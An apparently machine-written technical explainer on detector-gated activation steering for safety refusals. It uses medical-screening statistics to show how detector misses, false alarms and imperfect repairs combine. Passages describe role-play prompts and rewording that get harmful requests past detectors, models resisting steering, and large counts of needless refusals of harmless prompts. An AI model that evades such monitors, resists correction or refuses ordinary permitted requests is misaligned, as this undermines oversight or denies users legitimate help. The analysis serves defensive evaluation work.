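# Error compounding when a detector gates an internal model intervention

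## What a detector-gated intervention is, and how medical screening resembles it

A detector-gated intervention is a two-part safety mechanism inside a language model. The first part, a detector, reads the numbers that the model computes while processing a text and looks for signs of trouble, such as a request for help with a crime. If the detector fires, the second part changes those numbers while the model writes, which changes the reply. Otherwise, the model runs normally. Developers do not have to retrain the model for each new rule, and most users, who ask for nothing harmful, should never notice the mechanism.

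Both the detector and the intervention can fail. The detector may miss a harmful request, which then goes uncorrected, or flag an innocent one, which then gets an unnecessary intervention that can spoil a good answer. Even when the detector is right, the intervention may not fix the reply. Doctors face the same problem in screening programmes, where a cheap test on mostly healthy people decides who gets further tests and treatment. Medical researchers have studied the statistics of these programmes for more than half a century, and much of their work applies here.

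### Activations, probes and steering vectors

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the lists it receives, adds it to them and passes them on. The numbers at a given layer and token are the model's activations. Hermes 2 Pro, a small open model, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token at each layer, so a 50-token prompt produces 1,600 lists of activations. The model uses the last layer's output to predict the next token, adds that token to the text and starts again. Each run through the layers is called a forward pass, and a 300-token reply takes about 300 of them.

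Nobody designs these numbers to be readable. But texts that have something in common often produce activations that differ from other activations in a consistent direction, and a simple classifier can pick that up. Such a classifier is a probe. The one that Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, attach to each layer is typical. It multiplies every number in an activation $h$ by a learned weight, adds up the products and squashes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

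$$p = \sigma(\theta \cdot h + b)$$

Researchers fit the weights $\theta$ and the offset $b$ on two sets of examples, such as toxic and neutral sentences. The score then estimates how closely a new activation resembles those from the toxic set.

Steering uses the same geometry to push instead of to measure. The usual recipe takes the average activation over examples of a wanted behaviour and subtracts the average over examples of the unwanted one. The difference is a steering vector $v$, and during generation the developer adds a multiple of it to the activations at one or more layers:

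$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The model's weights stay the same, and the remaining layers compute from the altered activations. The strength $\alpha$ needs tuning because a small value may do nothing and a large one can make the text incoherent. According to *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026), the same vector can have different effects, depending on the activation it is added to and on what the later layers compute from the result.

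### Conditional Activation Steering

Steering every input in the same way also affects inputs that don't need it. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) steered a small Qwen model toward refusal, and it then refused to name two countries that use the euro. To address this, they introduced Conditional Activation Steering (CAST), which makes the steering depend on the prompt. With CAST, the model answered the question, though it wrongly gave the European Union as the first country, an error the steering didn't cause.

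CAST uses a behaviour vector to steer the model and a condition vector to detect when to steer it. To build the behaviour vector, Lee and colleagues combined 100 everyday instructions with 100 typical openings of a refusal or a compliant answer, which gave 10,000 contrasting pairs. They recorded the activations over those openings and used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which data vary most, to extract one vector $v$ per layer. They built the condition vector $c$ in the same way from different prompts, except that they averaged the activations over the whole prompt. A language model wrote 4,050 harmful prompts, 90 for each of 45 categories of harm, and the researchers matched each with a randomly drawn harmless instruction.

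At run time the two vectors meet in one formula:

$$h' = h + f\big(\mathrm{sim}(h,\ \mathrm{proj}_c h)\big)\cdot \alpha \cdot v$$

The term $\mathrm{proj}_c h$ is the part of the activation that lies along the condition vector. The function sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The similarity between $h$ and its projection is $|h \cdot c| / (|h||c|)$, the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the activation and the condition vector. In practice, the researchers first apply a tanh function to the projection to make its behaviour more predictable. The step function $f$ equals 1 if the similarity exceeds a threshold $\theta$ and 0 otherwise, so the refusal vector is added at full strength or not at all.

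In some layers harmful prompts score lower than harmless ones, so the gate fires when the score is below the threshold rather than above it. The gate for Hermes 2 Pro is at layer 7 and fires when the similarity falls below 0.048, while the gate for Zephyr is at layer 2 and fires above 0.558. These settings don't transfer between models, so an automatic search has to find them for each one. It tries combinations of layer, threshold and comparison direction over the first half of the network and keeps the one with the best F1 score on the training prompts. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of harmful prompts that the gate catches and the share of caught prompts that are harmful. The second share depends on the mix of prompts, and half of the prompts here were harmful, a higher proportion than most services receive.

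CAST checks the prompt once, during the first forward pass. If the condition holds, it adds the refusal vector on every later pass, so the vector affects each token of the reply. Nothing in the reply can switch the intervention on or off. In Hermes 2 Pro, CAST adds the vector at layers 15 and 17 to 24.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on 450 unseen harmful prompts from Sorry-Bench, a collection of requests that a model should refuse, and 500 unseen harmless prompts. They ran seven models without steering, with the refusal vector always on, and with the gate. Five of the seven models appear here.

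| Refusal rate (%) | Harmful: no steering | Harmful: always on | Harmful: gated | Harmless: no steering | Harmless: always on | Harmless: gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 (1.8B) | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
| Zephyr | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| Danube 3 | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 1.5 (32B) | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |

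The gate removes nearly all the needless refusals and keeps most of the wanted ones. On Hermes 2 Pro, it leads to refusals of about 15 percentage points fewer harmful prompts than steering every prompt does, most likely because the detector missed some of them. Danube 3 failed to refuse almost a quarter of harmful prompts even with the vector always on, so even a perfect detector could not have fixed this with that vector at that strength. The large Qwen model unexpectedly refused ten more prompts out of 450 with the gate than without it. This difference may be noise, or constant steering may have disrupted a few refusals that the model would have produced by itself.

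These end-to-end rates combine the detector's errors with the vector's and do not show how often the gate fired. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect refusal vector can fail even after a correct detection. Their scoring is also generous. They counted a response as a refusal if a classifier labelled it one or if it contained any of several listed words, including "sorry", "illegal", "harmful" and "consequences". A compliant answer to a question about crime could easily contain one of these words. This flaw affects all three conditions alike, so the size of the improvement is better supported than the exact rates.

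### Hard gates, soft gates and smaller ones

CAST's gate is hard. A prompt barely past the threshold gets the same dose as one far beyond it. A soft gate scales the dose by the detector's score:

$$h' = h + a \cdot g(x) \cdot d$$

Here $d$ is the steering direction, $a$ its full strength and $g(x)$ a number between 0 and 1 that the detector computes from the input. Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues (2026), in *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering*, add two such terms, one for false claims about a patient's record and one for users who press the model to change a correct answer. Their small medical model then kept its correct answers for longer under such pressure. In one of their examples, a user wrongly insists that the record names a different hospital service. The claim detector outputs 0.78 and the pressure detector outputs zero,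 so the model receives the first steering term at 78 per cent of full strength and does not receive the second. They also set a "do no harm" condition, which requires that when both detectors output zero, the activations, and so the answer, are exactly what they would have been without the mechanism.

A logistic probe's output is never exactly zero, so a soft gate built on one pushes every harmless input, though usually only slightly. Counting false alarms therefore requires choosing how large a push must be to qualify.

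Gates also differ in how often they run. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues rescale the intervention at every token and every steered layer. They trained their probes on averages over whole inputs, because there are no labels for which token makes a sentence toxic. Applying those probes to single tokens is a somewhat different task. The detector in *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) checks the prompt once, as CAST's does. It averages the cosine between the prompt's last activation and a refusal direction over all layers, and fires if the average is positive. *ALTSTEER* also reports that CAST's threshold fires on many harmless mathematics questions.

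Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, gate single neurons, meaning the individual numbers in an activation. (They class CAST among the methods that decide token by token, although the original version decides once per prompt.) A steering vector normally shifts all the numbers together, including those that carry no information about the behaviour and those that already look fine. GAPS puts two filters in front of each one:

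- A fixed filter keeps a neuron only if its values separate wanted from unwanted examples far better than chance. The measure is the probability that a random unwanted example scores higher than a random wanted one, which is one half for a useless neuron. With 700 examples of each kind, a neuron passes if the figure lies outside roughly 0.39 to 0.61.
- A moving filter looks at the neuron's current value at each step. It models the wanted and the unwanted values as two bell curves and lets the push through only if the current value is likelier under the unwanted curve.

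With lost capability capped at a fixed level, the per-token soft gate alone cut the toxic share of Gemma-3's continuations from 6.52 to 3.52 per cent, and adding the neuron filters cut it to 0.48 per cent. These results come from small models and one toxicity classifier. The moving filter also assumes in advance that wanted and unwanted text are equally likely, the same assumption used to set CAST's threshold.

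In activation capping, finally, detector and treatment are one and the same vector. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a direction $v$ along which a model's activations shift when it drifts out of its usual helpful persona. The rule is

$$h' = h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0)$$

The rule leaves the activation unchanged if its component along $v$ is at least $\tau$, and otherwise raises that component to $\tau$. (*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) calls this kind of lower limit a floor and uses "cap" for an upper limit.) A borderline false alarm does almost no harm, because the correction is only as large as the shortfall. On prompts that use role-play to extract harmful answers, the rule cut harmful responses by nearly 60 per cent with no loss on four capability tests. The researchers chose the layers and the value of $\tau$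 by their results on those same tests, so the figure is probably a little too high.

### Screening as a chain

WHO's *A short guide to cancer screening* (2022) describes a screening programme as a pathway that includes the test as only one step. Organisers identify the people to screen and invite them. People with an abnormal test go on to diagnosis, which separates true cases from false alarms. Those with confirmed cancer are treated, and the programme then collects data on outcomes, including cancers the test missed. The programme works only if every step works. The British government's guide, *NHS screening explained*, compares the test to a sieve. Most people pass through, and those who remain have a higher chance of having the condition and are offered further investigation.

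A gated intervention has a similar chain. The probe is the test, steering is the treatment, and the quality of the reply is the outcome. However, it tends to lack a confirmation step. A woman with a suspicious mammogram has more tests before anyone operates, whereas CAST goes straight from the test to the treatment.

Evaluators of a screening test sort the people tested into a table of four groups, and the same table can be used to sort a detector's inputs. Target inputs are those the detector should find, such as harmful requests.

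| | Target input | Any other input |
|---|---|---|
| **Detector fires** | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP), or false alarm |
| **Detector silent** | false negative (FN), or miss | true negative (TN) |

Sensitivity is the share of target inputs that the detector flags, TP / (TP + FN). Specificity is the share of other inputs that it leaves alone, TN / (TN + FP). The false-alarm rate (φ) is one minus specificity. Each of these rates is calculated from a single column, so none of them depends on how common target inputs are. The base rate for inputs is the share of all traffic that is target inputs, (TP + FN) divided by the total. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged inputs that are target inputs, TP / (TP + FP). It is calculated from the top row, which spans both columns, so it changes with the base rate.

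Base rates in screening are low. NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026) reports 19,291 cancers among 2.15 million women screened in England in 2024/25, or 9 in every 1,000. The true share is somewhat higher because mammograms miss some cancers. In CAST's test set, 450 of the 950 prompts were harmful, a base rate of 47 per cent.

A true positive does not always help the patient. WHO distinguishes three possibilities when a screening test correctly finds a cancer: early treatment may improve the outcome, it may change nothing, or the cancer would never have caused trouble and treatment only harms the patient. Doctors call the third case overdiagnosis.

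All three have a counterpart in steering. The push may turn a harmful reply into a harmless one, it may fail to, or the model may have been about to refuse anyway. Without steering, the small Qwen model refused 45.8 per cent of harmful prompts. If the gate flagged one of these, the detection was correct but there was nothing to repair. A detector can therefore have high sensitivity and do little good if most of the prompts it catches are ones the model already handled. Error recall, written $r_d$, accounts for this by counting only the outputs that would have been bad without steering. It is the share of those outputs that the detector flags.

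A cheap test can also lead to many further medical services. Kim, Daly and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Value Prostate-Specific Antigen Test for Prostate Cancer Screening*, followed 384,058 American men aged 70 and over who had a blood test for prostate cancer, which American guidelines advise against at that age. Of these men, 62.8 per cent received at least one further service, in most cases another blood test, while 5.5 per cent had a biopsy and 2.4 per cent had their prostate removed. Each dollar spent on the first test came with six more on follow-up. The billing records cannot show which of these services the men would have had anyway, and the tested men's total health spending rose no faster than that of untested men. Still, most of the harm and cost of a screening test comes from what follows it, and the same is true of a probe, which takes very little compute to run.

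### Where the comparison breaks down

Doctors cannot observe how a patient they treated would have fared without treatment. WHO notes that nobody can tell an overdiagnosed person from one whose life the treatment saved, and that doctors must offer treatment to everyone with a confirmed cancer. Medicine can therefore estimate overdiagnosis only for groups. A developer can observe the effect of steering in a single case by running a language model on the same prompt with and without it. If the model always picks its most probable next token, any difference between the two replies comes from the steering alone, as *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) explains of its own set-up, which also includes a run at zero strength as a control.

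Gating is also harder than medical screening because steering alters the activations that the detector reads, whereas a mammogram is over before treatment begins. Steering at one layer affects all the activations downstream, and *Steering Awareness* (2025) argues that a model can learn to detect it. This is a practical concern for gates that keep checking activations during generation. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues concede that they fit their probes on unsteered activations, but in use the probes read activations already steered at earlier layers. They answer that an activation already steered toward safety gets a lower score and therefore weaker steering, and that they measured all their results under these conditions. This partly addresses the concern, but accuracy measured on unsteered activations may not reflect the probes' accuracy in use. CAST avoids the problem on a first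 prompt, which it reads before steering anything. In a longer conversation, its steered replies become part of the text that the next check reads.

The model may also counteract the intervention. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models off topic. The output sometimes broke off, included a remark that something was wrong, and returned to the question while the steering was still active. This happened at a rate of 3.8 per cent in Llama-3.3-70B and less often in smaller models. This small effect might protect a model against hostile steering, but it could equally undo a safety correction, because the model has no means of distinguishing the two.

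A mammogram's sensitivity varies from one group of women to another, but patients don't try to lower it. Some users of a language model do try to get past its detector, rewording a harmful request until it gets through. In the tests behind *The Assistant Axis*, models gave harmful replies to between 0.5 and 4.5 per cent of a set of harmful questions when asked plainly, and to between 65.3 and 88.5 per cent when the prompt first cast the model in a suitable role. Those figures reflect the models' own training rather than a gate, but a gate faces the same users. Kwon and colleagues found that one rival detector, which compares each prompt with stored examples of harmful and harmless ones, classed many adversarial prompts as harmless. Once attackers have had time to experiment, a detector's sensitivity can be well below what its developers measured.

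## How errors in detection and correction combine

A gate does more good than harm if it turns more bad outputs into good ones than good ones into bad ones. This depends on both the detector's accuracy and the quality of the steering, because an output changes only when both act on it. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban et al., 2026) combines the two in a short formula for a system that corrects chemistry answers, and the same algebra applies to steering.

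### The error identity

Let $e_0$ be the base rate of bad outputs, meaning the share of a model's outputs that would be bad with no gate. We can then consider the gate's effect on bad and good outputs separately.

A bad output becomes good only if the detector flags it and the steering repairs it. The detector flags a share $r_d$ of the bad outputs (error recall), and the steering repairs a share $r_p$ of the flagged ones (the repair rate). So $r_d r_p$ of the bad outputs become good, and the remaining $1 - r_d r_p$ stay bad.

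A good output becomes bad only if the detector flags it by mistake and the steering then spoils it. The detector flags a share $φ$ of the good outputs (the false-alarm rate), and the steering spoils a share $ρ$ of those (the break rate). Adding the bad outputs from both groups gives the error rate with the gate in place:

$$e_1 = e_0(1 - r_d r_p) + (1 - e_0)\,φρ$$

Suppose a model produces 100,000 outputs, 2 per cent of which would be bad without a gate. The detector has an error recall of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.03. The steering has a repair rate of 0.5 and a break rate of 0.2.

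| Invented example | Bad without the gate | Good without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 2,000 | 98,000 |
| Flagged by the detector | 1,800 | 2,940 |
| Changed by the steering | 900 repaired | 588 broken |
| Bad with the gate | 1,100 | 588 |

The gate leaves 1,688 bad outputs, so the error rate falls only from 2.00 to 1.69 per cent. Although the detector catches nine in ten bad outputs, the total drops by less than a sixth. The gate created about a third of the bad outputs that remain.

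Without a gate, steering acts on every output, so $r_d$ and $φ$ both equal 1. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) uses this version of the formula for models that revise all their own answers. In the invented example, steering every output would repair 1,000 and break 19,600, raising the error rate to 20.6 per cent. A gate prevents most of this damage, but steering may still not be worthwhile. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports a medical question-answering test in which constant steering spoiled 63 answers and corrected 39, and the best gates only brought the net effect to about zero.

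### When the gate helps

The gate lowers the error rate if it repairs more than it breaks, which means that $e_0 r_d r_p$ must exceed $(1 - e_0)φρ$. Dividing both sides by $e_0 φ r_p$ separates the detector from everything else:

$$\frac{r_d}{φ} > \frac{1 - e_0}{e_0} \cdot \frac{ρ}{r_p}$$

The left side is how many times more likely the detector is to flag a bad output than a good one. Doctors call this the positive likelihood ratio, which *Likelihood ratios* defines as sensitivity divided by one minus specificity. The right side is the number of good outputs per bad one, multiplied by the ratio of the break rate to the repair rate. The detector must therefore be selective enough to offset both the rarity of bad outputs and how often steering breaks outputs compared with how often it fixes them. In the invented example, the left side is 30 and the right side is 49 × 0.4, or 19.6, so the gate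 helps. If bad outputs were rarer, the right side would be larger, and the same gate could do net harm.

The invented gate has only a small margin for error. With everything else fixed, it stops helping if the false-alarm rate rises from 3 to 4.6 per cent, the break rate rises from 20 to 31 per cent, or the repair rate falls from 50 to 33 per cent. A developer who estimated the break rate from 50 flagged good outputs could not reliably tell 20 per cent from 31. The condition also gives a repair and a break equal weight, although one may matter far more than the other.

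If steering does not correct a model's errors, even a perfect detector will not make it effective. *Defining the clinical pathway in cochrane diagnostic test accuracy reviews* makes the same point about medicine, where a test with 99 per cent accuracy may not improve patients' health if no effective treatment exists.

The calculation can also start from the flags. The medical primer *Health Economic Decision Tree Models of Diagnostics for Dummies* draws both kinds of tree, one that splits patients first by disease and one that splits them first by test result. For a gate, the second kind uses the positive predictive value (PPV), here the share of flagged outputs that would have been bad. The gate helps if

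$$\text{PPV} > \frac{ρ}{r_p + ρ}$$

In the invented example, 1,800 of the 4,740 flagged outputs are bad, so the PPV is 38 per cent, above the break-even value of 29 per cent. The form is convenient because a developer can estimate all three quantities from flagged outputs alone.

*Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) applies this form to a model that retries a question when a verifier flags its reasoning. Retrying corrected only about 12 per cent of the wrong answers and spoiled about three-quarters of the right ones. The break-even PPV was therefore 85.9 per cent, and the detector's PPV was 87.6 per cent. By this arithmetic, 540 retries produce a net gain of about eight correct answers. Either a perfect detector or doubling the repair rate to 24.5 per cent with the existing detector would raise the gain to about 66. A repair rate of 50 per cent would raise it to 187.

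Developers can measure the combined effect of detection and correction directly, without measuring each stage separately. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, studied AI agents with a critic, a second model that predicts failure during a task and then either undoes the agent's last action or adds a warning. They ran the agents with and without the critic and measured the share of failing tasks that it rescued ($r_d r_p$ in the identity) and the share of successful tasks that it ruined ($φρ$). They suggest a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks to measure these shares.

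In a household simulation, their pilot found that one agent failed 89 per cent of tasks without the critic. The critic rescued about 12 per cent of the failures and ruined about 56 per cent of the successes, which implies a gain of roughly 4.5 percentage points. On the full set of 202 tasks, the four versions of the intervention gained between 1.1 and 2.8 points, so the pilot got the direction right and the size too high. On a set of factual questions where agents usually succeeded, the same kind of critic cut one model's success rate from 64 to 38 per cent when it undid actions. Overall the critic separated failing runs from successful ones very well, with an AUROC of 0.94. (AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random bad case above a random good one.)

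The merged rates show whether to use a gate but not which part of it to improve, so Vasudev and colleagues also estimated the result of intervening only on tasks that the agent would have failed. With perfect detection, the gain is $e_0 r_p$. One agent failed 43 per cent of the factual questions and would have gained 7.7 points, the most that improving its critic alone could have achieved. This implies a repair rate of about 18 per cent.

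### A test on chemistry answers

Polat and colleagues report the most complete set of measured rates, though they correct errors by having the model regenerate text, not by steering its activations. Four models answered 528 prompts about chemical compounds and materials, some famous and some obscure. A program extracted checkable claims, such as a molecular formula, a crystal's symmetry group or a formation energy (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements). It compared each claim with public databases and physical rules. If a check failed, the program gave the model the correct value and asked for a new answer.

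Among the answers that the program could read, the error rate for molecular formulas fell from 22 per cent to 4 per cent after correction. If unreadable answers are counted as errors, the rate after correction was 25 per cent. Error recall on formulas was 0.82 and the repair rate was 0.97, so the identity gives an error rate of 0.22 × (1 − 0.82 × 0.97), or 4.5 per cent, close to the observed 4 per cent.

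This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The formula is an accounting identity, so it must hold if its assumptions do and the rates come from the same outputs. The calculation also leaves out the break term. Among 444 prompt-model pairs, 86 answers went from wrong to right and 6 from right to wrong. If false alarms caused those six, the full formula predicts about 5.9 per cent. The observed figure was lower because the two rates imply just under 80 repairs, fewer than the 86 that occurred.

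The problem is clearer for formation energies. The models started with 116 errors, and the program caught 19 per cent of them, or about 22. Yet 45 answers went from wrong to right, so over half of the improvements cannot have come from flags. Another 18 went from right to wrong. The most likely explanation is that the uncorrected and corrected answers came from separate runs, and models' answers vary between runs. The identity assumes that unflagged outputs stay the same. Even so, it predicts an error rate of about 25 per cent before counting answers that went from right to wrong, and the observed rate was 24 per cent. A good match in the overall error rate therefore does not show that the rates used to calculate it are right.

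A hard steering gate meets this assumption exactly if the model always picks its most probable next token. Most services pick tokens partly at random, so a developer testing with random sampling should also run the unsteered model twice and count how many outputs change between good and bad by chance.

The repair rate was between 0.80 and 0.97 for every type of claim, while error recall ranged from 0.19 to 0.94. Polat and colleagues conclude that detection was the bottleneck. Qwen3-235B got 59 per cent of its formation energies wrong, but the program caught none of the 57 errors and the model did not improve significantly. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, got half its formulas wrong and wrote them with subscript characters that the program could not read, so those errors also went uncorrected. Recall was also lower during correction than on saved answers. For formation energies it was 0.19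 rather than 0.31, because the model did not always repeat the claim in a form that the program could check.

Another detector, added to catch more of these errors, sampled eight answers to the same question and flagged the case if they disagreed too much. Recall on formation energies rose from 19 per cent to between 94 and 95 per cent where the program could extract a value, but accuracy stayed flat or fell slightly.

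The identity explains how that can happen. On Claude Sonnet 5's answers, the enlarged system flagged 94 per cent of all formation energies and also 94 per cent of the correct ones. Its likelihood ratio was therefore about 1, no better than flagging answers at random. Only 28 per cent of the flagged answers were wrong, so correction would have needed a repair rate at least 2.6 times the break rate just to break even. Repair also got harder. Disagreement among samples suggests that the model is unsure, but it does not supply the right value, so the model had to guess again. Only 46 per cent of the regenerated answers were correct. (Polat and colleagues make no causal claim about accuracy from this experiment.)

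A steering vector doesn't supply a correct value either. It can push a model toward refusing, which may be enough when a request is harmful, but it cannot supply a formula the model never learned. The high repair rates in the chemistry tests came from giving the model the answer, so they give little reason to expect detection to be the bottleneck in a steering gate. In *Detection Is Not Enough*, repair was the weaker stage.

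### Measuring each rate at its own stage

The identity multiplies rates together, so each rate must describe only the cases that reach its stage. HIV programmes report their results this way. According to UNAIDS's *Global HIV Factsheet* (2026), 88 per cent of people living with HIV in 2025 knew they had it, 89 per cent of those people were receiving treatment, and treatment had suppressed the virus in 95 per cent of those receiving it. Multiplying the three gives 74 per cent, the share of all people with HIV whose virus was suppressed. UNAIDS also reports that 78 per cent of all people with HIV were receiving treatment, but multiplying that figure by 88 per cent would exclude the undiagnosed twice.

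A gate has a second branch, for good outputs, where the same mistake can hide most of the harm. *When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026) describes a system that drafts answers to financial questions and sends some drafts for repair. It reports several versions of its results:

| Outcome | Across all drafts | Among drafts sent for repair |
|---|---|---|
| Missed requirements that the system fixed | 14.6% | 20.3% |
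| Satisfied requirements that it damaged | 2.1% | 5.3% |

The figures for drafts sent for repair correspond to $r_p$ and $ρ$, and those for all drafts correspond to the products $r_d r_p$ and $φρ$. If drafts that skip repair stay unchanged, dividing the figures for all drafts by those for drafts sent for repair gives the gate's rates, $r_d$ and $φ$. The gate sent about 72 per cent of the missed requirements and about 40 per cent of the satisfied ones for repair. The low overall damage of 2.1 per cent therefore does not reflect how often the gate sent correct work for repair. Damage among answers that changed was 8.4 per cent.

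In the invented example, the products are 0.45 for repairs and 0.006 for breaks. If a developer mistook them for the repair and break rates and multiplied by the detector's rates again, the formula would give 810 repairs, only 18 breaks, and an error rate of 1.21 per cent instead of 1.69. The mistake lowers the predicted benefit only slightly, because the detector flags most bad outputs, but it removes almost all of the predicted harm.

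Break and repair rates measured with constant steering can also be misleading. The break rate in the identity is the average over good outputs that the detector flags, which may be easier or harder to spoil than good outputs in general, and flagged bad outputs may likewise be easier or harder to repair. A developer who has only tested the vector on every prompt therefore needs to measure both rates again on the flagged prompts.

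### Error recall and sensitivity

In the formula, $r_d$ must be error recall, but most papers report sensitivity. For a safety gate, sensitivity usually covers all harmful prompts, including those the model would refuse anyway.

Suppose that 4,000 of the 100,000 prompts in the invented example are harmful. The model answers 2,000 of them, which accounts for all the bad outputs, and refuses the rest. The detector flags 1,800 of the answered prompts, 1,900 of the refused ones and 1,040 harmless prompts. Its accuracy then depends on what the developer counts:

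| Invented example | By prompt | By output without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of target cases flagged | 92.5% (sensitivity) | 90% (error recall) |
| Share of other cases flagged | 1.1% | 3% |
| PPV | 78% | 38% |

The detector and the flags are the same in both columns, but the 1,900 flagged refusals are true positives when counted by prompt and false alarms when counted by output, because those replies were already good. With the figures from the prompt column, the identity would give an error rate of 1.29 per cent instead of 1.69. The break rate must also be measured on the same group as the false-alarm rate. Steering toward refusal should seldom spoil a reply that was already a refusal, so a break rate measured only on harmless prompts would be too high to use with the 3 per cent figure.

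Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, compared prompt labels with reply labels for 41,944 replies from seven open models. The labels agreed only 50.46 per cent of the time, little better than chance given how common each label was. Although 53 per cent of prompts were labelled malicious, only 8.5 per cent of all prompts drew a harmful reply from at least one model. Part of this gap arises because the two sets of labels measure different things. More than four in five of the malicious labels marked prompt injections, which are attempts to override a model's instructions, rather than plainly harmful requests. The researchers judged replies by whether they complied with a malicious intent.

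Developers often tune gates by prompt as well. CAST's automatic search does this, and *C-ΔΘ* (2026) follows the same procedure when it uses CAST as a comparison. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) points out that evaluators also score safety monitors by prompt, regardless of whether the model would answer, and finds lower recall on the prompts the model does answer.

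A detector can instead be designed to predict bad outputs. In *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, Han, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained two small classifiers on a model's activations. One estimates the probability that the instruction is harmful and the other the probability that the model will comply, and their product estimates the chance of a harmful reply. If the product exceeds one half, the system switches on extra weights in the model's output layer that favour refusal, rather than using a steering vector. Three tokens into the reply, the detector for Llama-3.1-8B predicted harmful replies with an F1 score above 90 per cent. F1 combines error recall with PPV, so it doesn't give the value of $r_d$.

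Error recall also depends on both the detector and the model. In Mishra and colleagues' data, 509 prompts drew a harmful reply from at least one of seven models, but only 18 drew one from all seven. A developer who moves a detector to a new model or retrains the existing model has a different set of bad outputs to detect and must measure $r_d$ again, even if the prompts and the detector's sensitivity stay the same.

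## Base rates, thresholds and false alarms

The gate in the invented example lowers the error rate when 2 per cent of outputs would be bad without it. At 1 per cent, the same gate raises it, because in 100,000 outputs it repairs 450 and breaks 594. The detector and the steering work as well as before, but there are half as many bad outputs to repair and slightly more good ones to break.

### Positive predictive value and the break-even base rate

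Bayes' rule shows how much a flag means at a given base rate. Let $π$ be the base rate of target inputs and $s$ the detector's sensitivity. A random input is a target that the detector flags with probability $πs$, and some other input that it flags by mistake with probability $(1-π)φ$. The PPV is the first probability divided by the sum of the two:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{πs}{πs + (1-π)φ}$$

For bad outputs, the same formula holds with $e_0$ as the base rate and error recall $r_d$ in place of $s$. It is easier to use in the form of odds:

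$$\frac{\text{PPV}}{1-\text{PPV}} = \frac{π}{1-π} \cdot \frac{s}{φ}$$

The odds that a flag is correct equal the odds that the output was bad before the test, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The invented detector has a likelihood ratio of 30. If half of all outputs are bad, 30 flags are right for every one that is wrong. If one in a thousand is bad, about 33 flags are wrong for every one that is right.

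| Invented example: base rate of bad outputs | PPV | Repaired per 100,000 | Broken per 100,000 | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 22,500 | 300 | +22,200 |
| 10% | 77% | 4,500 | 540 | +3,960 |
| 2% | 38% | 900 | 588 | +312 |
| 1% | 23% | 450 | 594 | −144 |
| 0.1% | 3% | 45 | 599 | −554 |

The gate breaks even at the base rate where $e_0 r_d r_p = (1-e_0)φρ$, which is

$$e_0^* = \frac{φρ}{φρ + r_d r_p}$$

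In the invented example, this base rate is 0.006 / 0.456, or about 1.3 per cent. At that rate the PPV is 29 per cent, which is the break-even value from the previous section.

The positive predictive value (PPV) of a medical test also falls when the test moves from specialist clinics to general practice, where the disease is less common. Hazan, Salemme and colleagues (2026), in *Blood-Based Biomarkers for Alzheimer Disease in Primary Care*, consider a blood test with 90 per cent sensitivity and 75 per cent specificity, the minimum an American guideline sets for a first-stage test. If 20 per cent of 1,000 patients have the disease process, the test gives 180 true alarms and 200 false ones. At 15 per cent it gives 135 and 213, and the PPV falls from 47.4 to 38.8 per cent. They also warn that negative results look very reliable in such a population partly because the disease is uncommon. Similarly,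 if one prompt in a thousand were harmful, a safety detector that never fired would classify 99.9 per cent of prompts correctly.

### CAST with one harmful prompt in a thousand

CAST's refusal gate looked very selective on a test set in which 47 per cent of prompts were harmful. On the small Qwen model, it raised the refusal rate by 44.89 percentage points for harmful prompts and by 2.20 points for harmless ones. At these rates, if the model received a million prompts, of which 1,000 were harmful, the gate would add about 449 correct refusals and 21,978 wrong ones, or about 49 wrong refusals for each correct one.

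The same calculation for all seven models that Lee and colleagues tested gives a wide range:

| Per million prompts, 1,000 of them harmful | Added correct refusals | Added wrong refusals | Wrong per correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralDaredevil | 576 | 5,994 | 10 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 640 | 13,986 | 22 |
| OLMo | 331 | 7,992 | 24 |
| Qwen 1.5 (32B) | 60 | 1,998 | 33 |
| Qwen 1.5 (1.8B) | 449 | 21,978 | 49 |
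| Danube 3 | 236 | 11,988 | 51 |
| Zephyr | 524 | 65,934 | 126 |

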